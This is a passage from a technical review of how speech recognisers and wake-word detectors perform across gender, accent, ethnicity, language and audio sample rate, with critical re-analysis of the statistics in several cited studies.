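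Ethnicity could explain some of the gap between men and women, because all nine recognisers made the most errors for Black speakers, and men supplied many more of the clips in that group than women did. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, for example, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and an average of about 3.1% across the other groups. If men and women within each group had the same WER, and men supplied three quarters of the clips from Black speakers, a rough calculation gives a WER of about 5.7% for men and 3.8% for women, a ratio of 1.5. Even if every Black speaker in the dataset were a man, the ratio would reach only about 2.1, slightly below the measured ratio of 2.2.

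The dataset includes Black women, so its ethnic make-up cannot explain the whole gap in this recogniser. The model may also have done worse on Black men than on Black women, or a few men's recordings may have produced very poor results. The gender gap disappeared in Herron and colleagues' matched comparisons, but they used other recognisers, and their removal of outliers would hide a gap caused by a few very poor results. Fair-Speech is therefore weak evidence that recognisers generally do worse on men's voices.

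### Other languages and newer audits

*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, by Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024), extends the comparison to 19 languages. They tested Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on read sentences from Common Voice and FLEURS, and on public speeches from VoxPopuli, which covers 11 of the languages. Which gender was recognised more accurately depended on the language, the dataset and sometimes the recogniser. On average, both systems recognised women more accurately in FLEURS and VoxPopuli. The gaps were smaller in the speeches than in the read sentences, the opposite of the French broadcast result.

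Attanasio and colleagues report that the gaps are statistically significant, but their test makes significance easy to reach. They drew 1,000 random samples of the recordings and applied a t-test to the 1,000 results. Drawing more samples shrinks the estimated uncertainty without adding speakers, so with enough samples even a trivial gap would test as significant. The variation in the direction of the gaps is still informative, especially where a gap is large.

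Average error rates can obscure the effect on users. If a transcript with a WER above 20% is considered useless, Whisper failed on 40% of women's Arabic recordings in FLEURS and half of men's. In Dutch, it failed equally often for women and men.

More recent audits also show no consistent advantage for women or men. *AHELM* (2025) tested audio-language models, which accept both sound and text, on men's and women's recordings of the same FLEURS sentences. Most models showed no significant difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni did better on women's recordings. On a second test set, several other Gemini models did better on men's recordings. With so many models tested, a few differences of this size could arise by chance.

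*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) examined systems that transcribe individual speech sounds instead of words. Error rates were similar for men and women in three datasets, and neither group's were consistently higher. This is useful evidence about the voice itself, because such systems can rely less on knowledge of likely word sequences.

### Does the share of women in the training data matter?

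A shortage of women's recordings is the most common explanation for a gap that disadvantages women. Two experiments tested this explanation by changing the mix of women's and men's recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. In *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) trained recognisers from scratch. In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) further trained the small version of Whisper. Before that training, Whisper's WER was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men.

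| Women's share of training recordings | From scratch, women | From scratch, men | Whisper, women | Whisper, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

In the recognisers trained from scratch, the gap narrowed as the share of women in the training data rose, from 5.6 points with no women to 1.3 points with 70% women. It reversed only when there were no men, and that difference was not significant. The two single-gender training sets were also smaller than the others. A severe shortage of women's voices clearly does harm, but a gap remained when women and men had equal shares.

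The choice of individuals in the training data also affected accuracy. Garnerin and colleagues built two further training sets, each half women and half men, from different selections of recordings. The overall WER was 9.3% with one and 7.7% with the other, a difference about as large as the gap between men and women in either model. Retraining on the same data from a different random starting point had no significant effect, so the difference probably came from the recordings.

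Whisper's results show no such trend. Additional training with no women's speech nearly closed the gap, and most of the other mixes left accuracy slightly lower for men. Whisper had already been trained on a vast amount of speech, so the gender mix of a few hundred extra hours probably mattered less than the exposure to audiobooks.

ElGhazaly and colleagues' conclusion that 60% to 70% women gives the best balance of accuracy and fairness is hard to trust. Men's WER was 9.2% with 60% women, 7.7% with 70% and 10.2% with 80%, and the gender mix itself is unlikely to make WER fall and rise so sharply. The researchers report one model per mix and tested on only 33 speakers, so the choice of recordings could easily explain these changes.

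### Accent, pitch and noise

*No Pitch Left Behind*, by Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), reports on a recogniser that was less accurate for men on one test set and less accurate for women on another. It was trained on TED talks in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. The WER was 8.5% for women and 10.8% for men on the first set of talks, and 8.7% for women and 6.6% for men on the second. The training data were the same for both tests, so the share of women in them cannot explain the reversal.

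Fucci and colleagues suspect that the speakers' accents explain the difference between the two test sets. In the second set, 10 of the 12 speakers were American. In the first, only a third were, and the men had accents from Northern Europe to Kenya, while most of the non-American women were native speakers from Canada or Australia. The researchers did not test this explanation by matching speakers on accent, but it fits the figures, since men's error rate changed much more than women's between the sets.

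Pitch is another possible cause of the gender gaps. Women do not do worse in most tests, as they would if high voices were harder to recognise in general, but a recogniser could still make more errors on pitches that are rare in its training data. Attanasio and colleagues found no clear trend linking each language's gender gap to the pitch, loudness and speaking rate of its men and women. They found one strong correlation with pitch, for SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli, but it could be a coincidence because they tested so many combinations of measure, system and dataset. Across individual sentences, the three measures together explained an average of 3% of the variation in error rates. Differences in vocabulary, such as the number of names, explained little more.

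ElGhazaly and colleagues argue that a wider range of pitch in the training data improves accuracy, citing the poor results of some of their models with unbalanced data. But their model with no women in its additional training data had an overall WER of 8.5%, slightly better than the 8.7% of the model with equal shares of women and men.

Attanasio and colleagues did find one measure that correlates with the gap. They trained simple classifiers to determine a speaker's gender from the values Whisper's network computes when it processes speech. In languages where the classifiers succeeded more often, the gap tended to shift in favour of women, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 19 languages. This correlation does not establish a cause. The pattern may depend on how many men and women Whisper was trained on in each language, but OpenAI has not released that information, and neither has Meta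 for SeamlessM4T.

Background noise can change the result as well. In *Evaluating Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms at the Phoneme Scale Across Genders*, Monir, Magron and Serizel (2025) mixed LibriSpeech recordings with noise that had the same spectrum as speech, simulated the four microphones of a pair of hearing aids, and cleaned up the sound with three algorithms. They then averaged the WER of five recognisers:

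| Speech level relative to noise | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 decibels below | 61.4% | 70.2% |
| Equal | 27.2% | 31.6% |
| 5 decibels above | 16.5% | 17.9% |

Men had significantly more errors in the two noisier conditions, but not in the quietest. Garnerin and colleagues and ElGhazaly and colleagues found the opposite for their initial models on LibriSpeech without added noise. The clean-up algorithms removed more noise from women's speech and distorted its bursts less, as in *p* and *t*. Part of the difference may therefore come from the algorithms, but the experiment did not include noisy speech without them for comparison. The results still show that a gap in quiet recordings may not predict the gap in noisy places such as a kitchen or a car.

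### People and voices outside the two labels

Almost all of these studies compare only women and men. Hutiri and colleagues kept only the Common Voice clips labelled male or female, and Veliche and colleagues left out non-binary participants because there were too few for a reliable result. Attanasio and colleagues made a first attempt at a wider comparison, using Common Voice speakers of five languages who had chosen the label "Other". SeamlessM4T's error rate for these speakers was 53% higher than for men in Catalan and 39% higher in English. Whisper's error rate for them was no different from men's in English and 2% lower in Spanish. Each language had between eight recordings (Catalan) and 86 (Spanish), so these figures mainly show how little data there is for this group.

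The two labels also combine several things that could affect recognition. In Common Voice they reflect how people identify, while the usual explanations for a gap are vocal anatomy, speech habits or the amount of similar training data. A transgender woman might choose "female" or "Other", and a researcher could not infer the pitch of her voice from either label. Researchers need labels to find out whether a product works equally well for women, men and non-binary people. To explain a gap, Garnerin and colleagues propose measuring pitch and speaking rate directly and checking how well the training recordings cover the range of voices in the test.

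## How large are the gaps between accents and languages?

Modern speech recognisers often make about twice as many errors for the worst-served accent as for the best-served one, which is a larger gap than most between women and men. There is too little evidence to estimate the accent gap for wake words. Comparisons between languages are even harder to interpret, because languages differ in their training data and test words as well as their sounds.

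### A Spanish wake word

The most direct evidence on accents and wake words comes from López and colleagues. Their OK Aura corpus contains about 5,800 clips from 546 people. Some clips contain the wake phrase "OK Aura", alone or within a longer sentence, and others contain phrases that a detector could easily confuse with it, such as "Hola Laura". Speakers from central southern Spain are over-represented in the training and validation clips, outnumbering speakers from northern Spain by about six to one.

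The detector is a small network with 145,600 parameters. López and colleagues measured its F1 score on a test set of 47 speakers before trying any remedies, leaving out groups with fewer than 20 clips. They do not report error counts, so the last column gives counts inferred from their scores. The inference assumes that the clip counts beside the scores refer to wake-word clips, in which case only one error count fits each score.

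| Group | Speakers | Wake-word clips | F1 | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 27 | 296 | 0.9863 | 8 |
| Women | 20 | 204 | 0.9825 | 7 |
| Aged 21–30 | 11 | 115 | 0.9956 | 1 |
| Aged 31–40 | 11 | 118 | 0.9828 | 4 |
| Aged 41–50 | 24 | 265 | 0.9827 | 9 |
| Central southern Spain | 26 | 278 | 0.9873 | 7 |
| Southern Spain | 7 | 84 | 0.9818 | 3 |
| Northern Spain | 7 | 70 | 0.9781 | 3 |
| Non-native speakers | 4 | 39 | 0.9870 | 1 |

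The predictive disparity is 0.0038 for sex, 0.0129 for age and 0.0092 for accent. These differences amount to a few clips. The women's score fits 197 detected wake words and 7 misses. One more miss would have lowered it by about 0.0025:

$$\frac{2\times197}{2\times197+7}=0.9825\qquad\qquad\frac{2\times196}{2\times196+8}=0.9800$$

The gap between men and women therefore equals about one and a half missed clips. If the detector had caught two more of the women's clips, women would have scored higher.

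The accent gap is even less reliable, because the northern group has only 70 clips and each miss lowers its F1 by about 0.007. Two fewer misses would have moved northern speakers from the lowest score of the four accent groups to the highest. If the ten errors among northern and central southern speakers had been distributed at random across their clips, northern speakers would have had at least three about a third of the time. The evidence for a gap would be weaker still if all three northern errors came from one person, which is possible.

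The test also leaves out the accents that might matter most. The corpus labels Caribbean, Chilean, Mexican and several other Latin American accents, but none of them appears in the published breakdown of the test set. A detector trained mainly on speakers from central Spain could do much worse on speakers from Mexico City, and these scores would not show it. López and colleagues tested several remedies against this baseline, so its uncertainty also affects their results.

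### Smart speakers in 2018

Tests of spoken commands cover more accents, but they mostly measure what happens after the wake word. In the best-known test, from 2018, the *Washington Post* and two research groups had more than 100 people in nearly 20 US cities dictate thousands of commands to smart speakers. One of the groups, the company Globalme, used 70 preset commands such as "Add a new appointment". According to the account published by NDTV, Google Home was 3% less likely to respond accurately to people with Southern accents than to people with Western ones, and Alexa understood Midwestern accents 2% less often than East Coast ones. VentureBeat reported that the devices misinterpreted people whose first language was Spanish 6% more often than people from the West Coast.

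The accuracy gap was larger for some kinds of command than it was overall. Engadget's *Voice assistants still have problems understanding strong accents* (2018) reports an overall accuracy loss of up to 4.2% for Spanish accents. In media playback, however, accuracy was 79.9% for a Spanish accent and 91.8% for a comparison group, so commands failed about two and a half times as often with the Spanish accent. The gap may have been larger there because requests for music often contain names, which are hard to predict from the rest of the sentence.

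The investigation's most widely repeated figure, 30%, has much weaker support. It appears to come from an analysis by the data scientist Julia Silge for the other research group, Pulse Labs. In *Amazon Alexa and Accented English*, Silge (2018) compared Alexa's transcripts with three news headlines that people had read aloud, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. The median count was over 30% higher for non-native speakers than for people with a standard American accent, while Southern, British and Australian accents made no clear difference.

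Only 20 of the 99 recordings came from non-native speakers, though. The difference in means was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), and Silge calculated that she would need about 93 recordings per group to detect a gap of that size reliably. VentureBeat reported her result under a headline claiming that the assistants were 30% less likely to understand non-American accents. Her result doesn't show that, because an assistant may still respond correctly when its transcript has 30% more wrong characters.

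### Black and White speakers in the United States

The most cited study of gaps in transcription accuracy is by Allison Koenecke and colleagues (2020). They tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 White speakers, using snippets of 5 to 50 seconds matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reports that the average WER in the study was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

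Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause. Ngueajio and Washington (2022), in *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, describe three checks:

- The recognisers' vocabularies covered a larger share of the Black speakers' words than of the White speakers' words, so missing words could not explain the gap.
- Three publicly available language models found the Black speakers' sentences easier to predict on average, although the models did prefer standard English grammar.
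- When Black and White speakers said identical phrases, the WER for Black speakers was still about twice as high.

The last check points most clearly to pronunciation. It doesn't rule out the recordings themselves as a cause, because the interviews with Black and White speakers came from different collections, made in different places. But within the Black group, the WER was higher in places where people used more features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own pronunciation and grammar. Recording differences between the two collections alone would not produce that pattern.

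Grammar probably contributes too. Ngueajio and Washington describe a study by Martin and Tang of the "habitual be", as in "she be working", which means she works regularly. Google's recogniser and the open-source system DeepSpeech both misrecognised this "be" more often than other uses of the word, and made more errors in the words around it. Such constructions are rare, so they may have little effect on an overall WER.

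Six years later, the gap remains. The benchmark by Ginjala and colleagues gives word error rates by ethnicity on Fair-Speech. The table shows four of the seven ethnic groups and six of the nine recognisers.

| Recogniser | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian | Max-min ratio, all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 26.3% | 41.6% | 30.2% | 28.7% | 1.58 |
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 4.6% | 4.04 |
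| Whisper medium | 9.8% | 12.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% | 3.28 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 5.6% | 3.3% | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 2.8% | 3.03 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 2.28 |

Whisper's max-min ratio fell from 4.04 to 3.13 as the model grew, because its errors fell by 45% for Black speakers and by only 29% for Asian speakers, the best-served group. Veliche and colleagues found a similar drop, from 3.8 with Whisper small to 2.6 with large-v2, an earlier version of the large model.

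The two teams report different error rates for White speakers. Ginjala and colleagues found almost equal error rates for Black and White speakers with large-v3, and concluded that a larger Whisper model narrows the racial gap. But their WER for White speakers with Whisper small, 10.5%, is more than twice the 4.5% that Veliche and colleagues measured with a model of the same name and size on the same dataset. The two tests gave roughly similar results for Black and Asian speakers.

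Whisper's 30-second window may explain the discrepancy, since some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. If the software transcribed only the first 30 seconds, a group with more long recordings would appear to do worse. Neither team reports recording lengths by group, so this is a guess. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the nearly equal WERs for Black and White speakers with Whisper large-v3 are doubtful. With large-v2, Veliche and colleagues found a WER of 9.5% for Black speakers and 4.0% for White speakers.

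Simple averages can also understate a gap. The best recogniser that Veliche and colleagues trained had a WER of 4.9% for Black speakers, 4.0% for White speakers and 5.1% for Hispanic speakers. In their speaker-level regression, however, Black speakers had about twice the error rate of either White or Hispanic speakers. A few speakers with very high error rates could raise the White and Hispanic averages without affecting the typical speaker in those groups.

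Ethnicity is also only a rough stand-in for accent. Many Black Americans do not speak African American Vernacular English, or speak it only in some settings.

First language is no better as a measure of accent in this dataset. Ginjala and colleagues report a max-min ratio of 15 between first languages for Whisper small, with a WER of 1.0% for Filipino speakers and 14.3% for French speakers. They included every language with at least 50 clips, but the average participant recorded 45, so the smallest groups may consist of one or two people. The ratio may reflect those individuals more than their languages.

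### Accents and Whisper's inserted words

Common Voice 24 has labels for accent itself, supplied by its volunteers. Ginjala and colleagues tested six accent groups, which ranged in size from 51 clips (African-accented English) to 1,193 (American English). The last column of the table compares only the two largest groups, Indian and American.

| Recogniser | US | England | Canada | Australia | African | Indian | Max-min ratio | Indian/US ratio |
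|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 16.4% | 16.5% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 2.13 | 1.54 |
| Whisper small | 11.5% | 13.1% | 6.3% | 8.0% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 3.23 | 1.53 |
| Whisper medium | 8.8% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 6.4% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 3.15 | 1.50 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.5% | 7.7% | 3.6% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 19.0% | 5.34 | 2.55 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 5.8% | 6.7% | 4.6% | 4.4% | 8.0% | 7.8% | 1.82 | 1.35 |
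| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 5.8% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% | 2.00 | 1.23 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 8.3% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% | 3.30 | 1.24 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 10.6% | 9.4% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 16.1% | 12.9% | 3.74 | 1.21 |

Every recogniser made the most errors on Indian or African accents. Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian-accented speech than Whisper small, which has a sixth as many parameters, but better on the other five accents.

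Inserted words account for nearly all of the rise in the max-min ratio from Whisper small to large-v3. For Indian-accented speech, Whisper small inserted 3.2 words per 100 words in the correct transcript, Whisper medium 1.5 and large-v3 9.6. Without insertions, the error rate for this speech fell with model size, from 14.4% to 11.7% to 9.4%. The max-min ratio without insertions is about 3.0 for the small model and 3.1 for large-v3.

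Whisper can insert so many words because its decoder also relies on its own earlier output. When the audio provides little useful information, the decoder can continue from that output alone and get stuck repeating a phrase. In one case, the speaker read a sentence about an officer named Boyd, and Whisper large-v3 produced "the 1st day of" over and over.

Very few recordings may be responsible for what Ginjala and colleagues call a hallucination problem with Indian-accented speech. They estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of the recordings, and the 95% interval for the Indian-accent WER was 9.5% to 43.5%. The lower end is almost the same as the error rate without insertions. This would be expected if a handful of recordings contain most of the inserted words, because some random samples would miss them all.

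One or two transcripts with long runs of inserted words could account for most of the increase. The software let Whisper produce up to 440 tokens (words or parts of words) per recording, and large-v3 inserted 495 words in total across the 511 Indian-accented recordings.

The tests with added silence support the same conclusion. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, the WER of large-v3 fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents and rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for English ones. With a shorter silence, Whisper small's max-min ratio rose from 3.2 to 15 because its WER for African accents more than quadrupled. The African-accented clips contain only about 500 words, so one loop of about 330 words would be enough to cause the whole increase.

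These loops are a real fault, and a user who gets one loses the entire transcript. The share of recordings that end in a loop, measured for each accent over many more speakers, would be a better test than WER of whether loops happen more often to people with Indian accents.

### Do language-model decoders widen accent gaps?

The newest recognisers pass the processed sound to a large language model already trained on text, much of it standard written English. The model might therefore transcribe an unfamiliar pronunciation as a more common phrase, which would hurt speakers with less common accents most.

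The benchmark results show no sign of this. The Indian/US ratio is 1.54 for wav2vec 2.0, which has no language model, and between 1.21 and 1.47 for the five recognisers built on large language models. Those five also have much lower error rates. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 7.8% for Indian accents, lower than wav2vec 2.0's WER for any accent. Knowledge of likely word sequences seems to help these speakers too, perhaps because it can help identify an unclear sound.

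Training data could explain some of the improvement, since the recognisers were trained on different recordings. The language models' training text may also have included the test sentences, many of which come from Wikipedia. That would lower the error rates for all speakers, and it could shrink a gap if the models filled in memorised sentences.

Ginjala and colleagues argue that how a recogniser compresses audio matters more than the size of its language model. The Granite models compress the audio into a short summary before passing it to the language model, while the Qwen3 models keep more detail. In their view, the summary loses fine differences in pronunciation. The max-min ratios of 1.82 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 3.30 for Granite-Speech-2B seem consistent with this.

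The Indian/US ratios, however, are slightly smaller for both Granite models than for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The max-min ratio looks worse for Granite-Speech-2B partly because its WER on Canadian speech was so low, at 3.1% against 4.6% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. With only 99 Canadian clips, this difference is about 15 words. The argument about compression may still be right, but testing it requires recognisers that have the same training data and differ only in how much they compress.

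Good results on clear recordings may not carry over to noisy ones. When Ginjala and colleagues added noise 10 decibels quieter than the speech, the WER of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents and from 5.8% to 7.4% for American ones. The ratio between the two error rates grew from 1.35 to 1.53.

### Why were the Kinyarwanda keyword spotters less accurate?

Languages are easiest to compare in the keyword-spotting experiment by Hutiri and colleagues, because they used the same networks and settings for English, German, French and Kinyarwanda. The Kinyarwanda models were considerably less accurate than the rest. Hutiri and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the smaller amount of training data or the language itself, which belongs to a different family from the other three, but they did not try to separate the two effects.

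The number of clips does not look like a sufficient explanation. Each dataset has 35 keywords:

| Language | Clips in total | Average per keyword |
|---|---|---|
| English | 200,628 | 5,732 |
| German | 85,572 | 2,445 |
| French | 75,644 | 2,161 |
| Kinyarwanda | 53,608 | 1,532 |

French has less than 40% as many clips as English, yet the French models did not show the same sharp loss of accuracy. Kinyarwanda has about 70% as many clips as French. Accuracy could still drop suddenly below some minimum amount of data, but nothing in these four datasets suggests that this minimum is between 1,500 and 2,200 clips per keyword.

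A shortage of speakers is a more plausible explanation. A network learns less about how voices vary from a thousand clips of 20 people than from a thousand clips of 500 people. But the published figures don't include speaker counts, so they don't show how much variety each dataset contains. Some speakers also appear in both the training and test data. This overlap would be greater in a dataset with few speakers, which would offset some of the loss in measured accuracy.

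The sounds of the language could matter too. Kinyarwanda distinguishes some words by pitch, and MFCCs discard much of the pitch information. But the gaps could also come from the choice of keywords. Hutiri and colleagues took the most frequent words in each language that had more than three letters, and skipped any word that began with the same three letters as one already chosen. The resulting lists may differ in how long the words are and how similar they sound, and a list with several near-rhymes is harder than a list of very different words in any language.

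A fairer comparison would first cut the English, German and French datasets to the size of the Kinyarwanda one, with the same number of speakers and clips per keyword. If the three European languages then did as badly as Kinyarwanda, the amount and variety of data would be the likely cause of the original gap. If they stayed well ahead, the next step would be to match the keywords in all four languages by length and by how similar they are to one another. A gap that remained after both steps would be much better evidence that the front end or the network suits the sounds of some languages better than those of others.

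### Comparing error rates across languages

In speech recognition, word error rate (WER) is also hard to compare across languages because it depends on how each language divides speech into words. "I love you" is three words in English and one in Kinyarwanda, *ndagukunda*. If a recogniser gets a single vowel wrong, the WER could be 33% in English and 100% in Kinyarwanda. Languages that build long words out of many parts will tend to have higher WERs even when the recogniser doesn't mishear more sounds.

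Spelling has a similar effect. The French phrases *il parle* ("he speaks") and *ils parlent* ("they speak") sound the same. A recogniser that writes one for the other has identified every sound correctly but got both words wrong. In a language with more regular spelling, identifying the sounds correctly usually gives the correct word.

Counting wrong characters instead of wrong words reduces the problem of word length, and researchers usually do this for languages such as Mandarin that do not put spaces between words. But characters also differ between languages, since a Chinese character represents a whole syllable and a French letter may be silent. The test material varies too, and may be carefully read sentences for one language and spontaneous conversation for another.

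Comparing speaker groups within each language avoids much of this problem, because the same words and spelling rules apply to both groups. A study could compare the WER ratio between regional accents in French with the ratio in Kinyarwanda. Even then, a ratio of 2 would affect users differently if the best-served group had a WER of 3% in one language and 30% in the other.

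## Does a lower sample rate widen the gap between women and men?

A lower sample rate probably widens the gap between women and men, but only slightly. In the largest experiment, the gap was about one percentage point wider with 8 kHz audio than with 16 kHz audio, and the choice of recordings mattered far more than the sample rate. A plausible cause is that 8 kHz audio lacks the high frequencies that help to identify sounds such as *s*, but no study has shown that losing these frequencies adds more errors for women than for men.

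### The effect in keyword spotting

Hutiri and colleagues trained half of their 17,280 models on 16 kHz audio and half on 8 kHz audio. Median accuracy was lower at 8 kHz for both networks. Median reliability bias was higher at 8 kHz in four of the five datasets and lower in the fifth, Kinyarwanda. The low-latency CNN tended to have a wider gap than the larger network, but this difference was less clear than the difference in accuracy. Pruning also widened the gap more at 8 kHz than at 16 kHz.

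They used an analysis of variance to measure the size of these effects. This method adds up the squared differences between each model's bias and the average bias of all models, then divides the total among the possible sources of variation.

| Source of variation in reliability bias | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 62.44 | 59.3% |
| Network | 0.97 | 0.9% |
| Sample rate | 0.48 | 0.5% |
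| Differences between datasets in the effect of sample rate | 0.78 | 0.7% |
| Other settings and combinations | 5.14 | 4.9% |
| Unexplained | 35.44 | 33.7% |

Sample rate alone accounts for about 0.5% of the variation. We can convert that into an average change in the gap. Half of the models used each sample rate, so the averages of the two halves lie equally far from the overall average. If $d$ is the difference between the two halves, then

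$$0.477=17{,}280\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad d=2\sqrt{\frac{0.477}{17{,}280}}\approx 0.0105$$

A change of that size would widen a typical 5% gap between women's and men's scores to about 6%. By the same calculation, switching to the low-latency CNN raises reliability bias by 0.015. The analysis lists no separate effect for combining the two choices, so it gives no evidence that 8 kHz audio widens the gap more for the low-latency CNN than for the larger network. Both choices lower accuracy by more than they raise bias, with the average MCC falling by 0.028 with 8 kHz audio and by 0.086 with the low-latency CNN.

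The effect of sample rate also differed a lot between datasets, apparently mostly because of Kinyarwanda. If the other four datasets all changed by the same amount, the sums of squares imply that reliability bias rose by about 0.017 in each of them and fell by about 0.016 in Kinyarwanda.

The lower sample rate seems to have shifted the balance towards men in all four languages, including Kinyarwanda, which Hutiri and colleagues treat as an exception. The English, German and French models trained on Common Voice recordings already performed better for men, and women fell further behind at 8 kHz. The Kinyarwanda models performed better for women, so the narrower gap at 8 kHz means that women lost part of their lead.

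The results on Google Speech Commands are harder to interpret because the two networks tended to favour different genders. A wider gap could therefore mean that either women or men did worse relative to the other.

Individual models can also depart from the average. Among the models trained on Google Speech Commands, the most accurate version of the larger network had a reliability bias of 0.012 at 16 kHz and 0.010 at 8 kHz. For the most accurate low-latency CNN, the figures were 0.0007 at 16 kHz and 0.041 at 8 kHz. Comparing only these models would suggest that 8 kHz audio increases bias in the low-latency CNN but not in the larger network. But each figure comes from a single model, and models with slightly different feature settings could give quite different results.

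The experiment also changed two things at once. At the 8 kHz sample rate, the models lost everything above 4 kHz, but they received finer detail below it because the mel bands were narrower. To isolate the effect of the missing frequencies, a researcher could keep the 16 kHz bands and remove those above 4 kHz.

### Thousands of models, the same speakers

The p-value for the effect of sample rate on reliability bias is about 6 × 10⁻⁵². If sample rate made no difference, a result this strong would almost never occur by chance. But the p-value accounts only for variation between models, such as their feature settings and random starting points. The analysis counts every model as a separate observation, even though all the models for a dataset were tested on the same speakers.

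Two kinds of uncertainty affect the estimate. One comes from the models and shrinks as their number $M$ grows. The other comes from the choice of speakers and shrinks only as the number of speakers $n$ in each group grows. Roughly, the standard error of the change in the gap is

$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{speakers}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{models}}^2}{M}}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{speakers}}$ measures how much the effect of 8 kHz audio varies from person to person, and $\sigma_{\text{models}}$ how much the gap varies from model to model. The published analysis includes only the second term. It implies a standard error of about 0.0007, which is tiny beside the average increase of 0.0105.

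The first term could easily be larger. Suppose that the loss of accuracy at 8 kHz varies between speakers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and that a test set contains 50 women and 50 men. The first term alone then gives a standard error of one point:

$$5\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{50}}=1$$

An increase of one point in the gap would be no larger than the typical difference between one random choice of speakers and another.

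The agreement between datasets is better evidence, because they contain different speakers. If sample rate had no real effect, the balance would shift in the same direction in all four Common Voice datasets about one time in eight. The agreement therefore makes a real effect more likely, but one in eight is a far higher probability than 6 × 10⁻⁵². The Kinyarwanda result is the least secure of the four, because Hutiri and colleagues estimate that this dataset has an order of magnitude fewer speakers than the others, though they do not give exact counts.

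A better analysis would calculate how much accuracy each test speaker loses at 8 kHz, averaged over the models, and then compare the losses of women and men. It would need no new recordings, and its uncertainty would reflect the number of people in the test.

### What disappears above 4 kHz

An 8 kHz recording loses much of the energy in *s*. A speaker makes this sound by forcing air through a narrow gap behind the upper teeth, and the small space in front of the gap amplifies the high frequencies in the hiss.

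The tube formula for vowels gives a rough idea of which frequencies these are. If the space in front of the gap is 2 cm long, its lowest resonance is

$$\frac{35{,}000}{4\times 2}=4{,}375\text{ Hz}$$

When the space in front of the tongue is 1.7 cm long, as it might be in *s*, it resonates at about 5,150 Hz. Women have smaller mouths on average, and their *s* tends to be higher than men's, although the position of the tongue and lips also matters. In *sh*, the tongue is further back, so the space in front of it is longer. A 3 cm space resonates at about 2,900 Hz, well below the 4,000 Hz limit of an 8 kHz recording.

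A cut at 4 kHz removes the strongest part of many speakers' *s*, but it probably leaves more of the hiss in a typical man's voice than in a typical woman's. What remains of an *s* can sound like an *f*, which is why people spelling a name over the telephone often add "S for Sierra".

If this explanation is right, lowering the sample rate should reduce accuracy more for words with an *s* sound than for words without one, and the difference should be larger for women. Researchers could test this with existing data. Google Speech Commands includes both "yes" and "no", but Hutiri and colleagues did not publish results for each keyword. The gap might also depend on the wake word, since "Alexa" contains an *s* sound and "OK Aura" does not.

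An experiment with spliced recordings offers some indirect evidence about how much these consonants matter. In *Subjective and objective experiments on the influence of speaker's gender*, Madhavaraj, Ananthapadmanabha and Ramakrishnan (2018) took sentences read by both a man and a woman and swapped the unvoiced segments between the two recordings. Unvoiced segments are those without vocal fold vibration. Here they were silences, hisses such as *s* (fricatives) and bursts such as *t* (stops), and together they usually make up nearly half of a sentence.

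Fifty listeners, half of them women, judged whether each recording contained one speaker or two. They noticed the swap in at most 0.4% of cases. When the researchers also swapped two consecutive voiced segments, listeners noticed more than 99% of the time.

Recognisers were more sensitive than people. Madhavaraj and colleagues trained separate recognisers on men and on women, and measured the share of speech sounds each got wrong. The table gives results for their most advanced design.

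| Test recordings | Men's speech, recogniser trained on men | Women's speech, recogniser trained on women |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 16.8% | 18.6% |
| Silences and stops from the other gender | 18.2% | 20.7% |
| All unvoiced segments from the other gender | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| All unvoiced and two voiced segments from the other gender | 23.2% | 26.3% |

Swapping all the unvoiced segments added 1.8 points to the error rate for men's speech and 2.9 points for women's. Most of the increase came from silences and stops. Swapping the fricatives as well added only 0.4 points for men and 0.8 for women.

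Even these increases may overstate the effect of gender, because splicing can cause errors. The recogniser trained on women got 26.3% of sounds wrong when some segments of women's speech were replaced with a man's, and 26.1% wrong when all the speech came from men. If gender were the only cause of the extra errors, the spliced speech should have had fewer errors than the men's speech. The recogniser also adapts to each speaker, which is harder when a sentence contains two.

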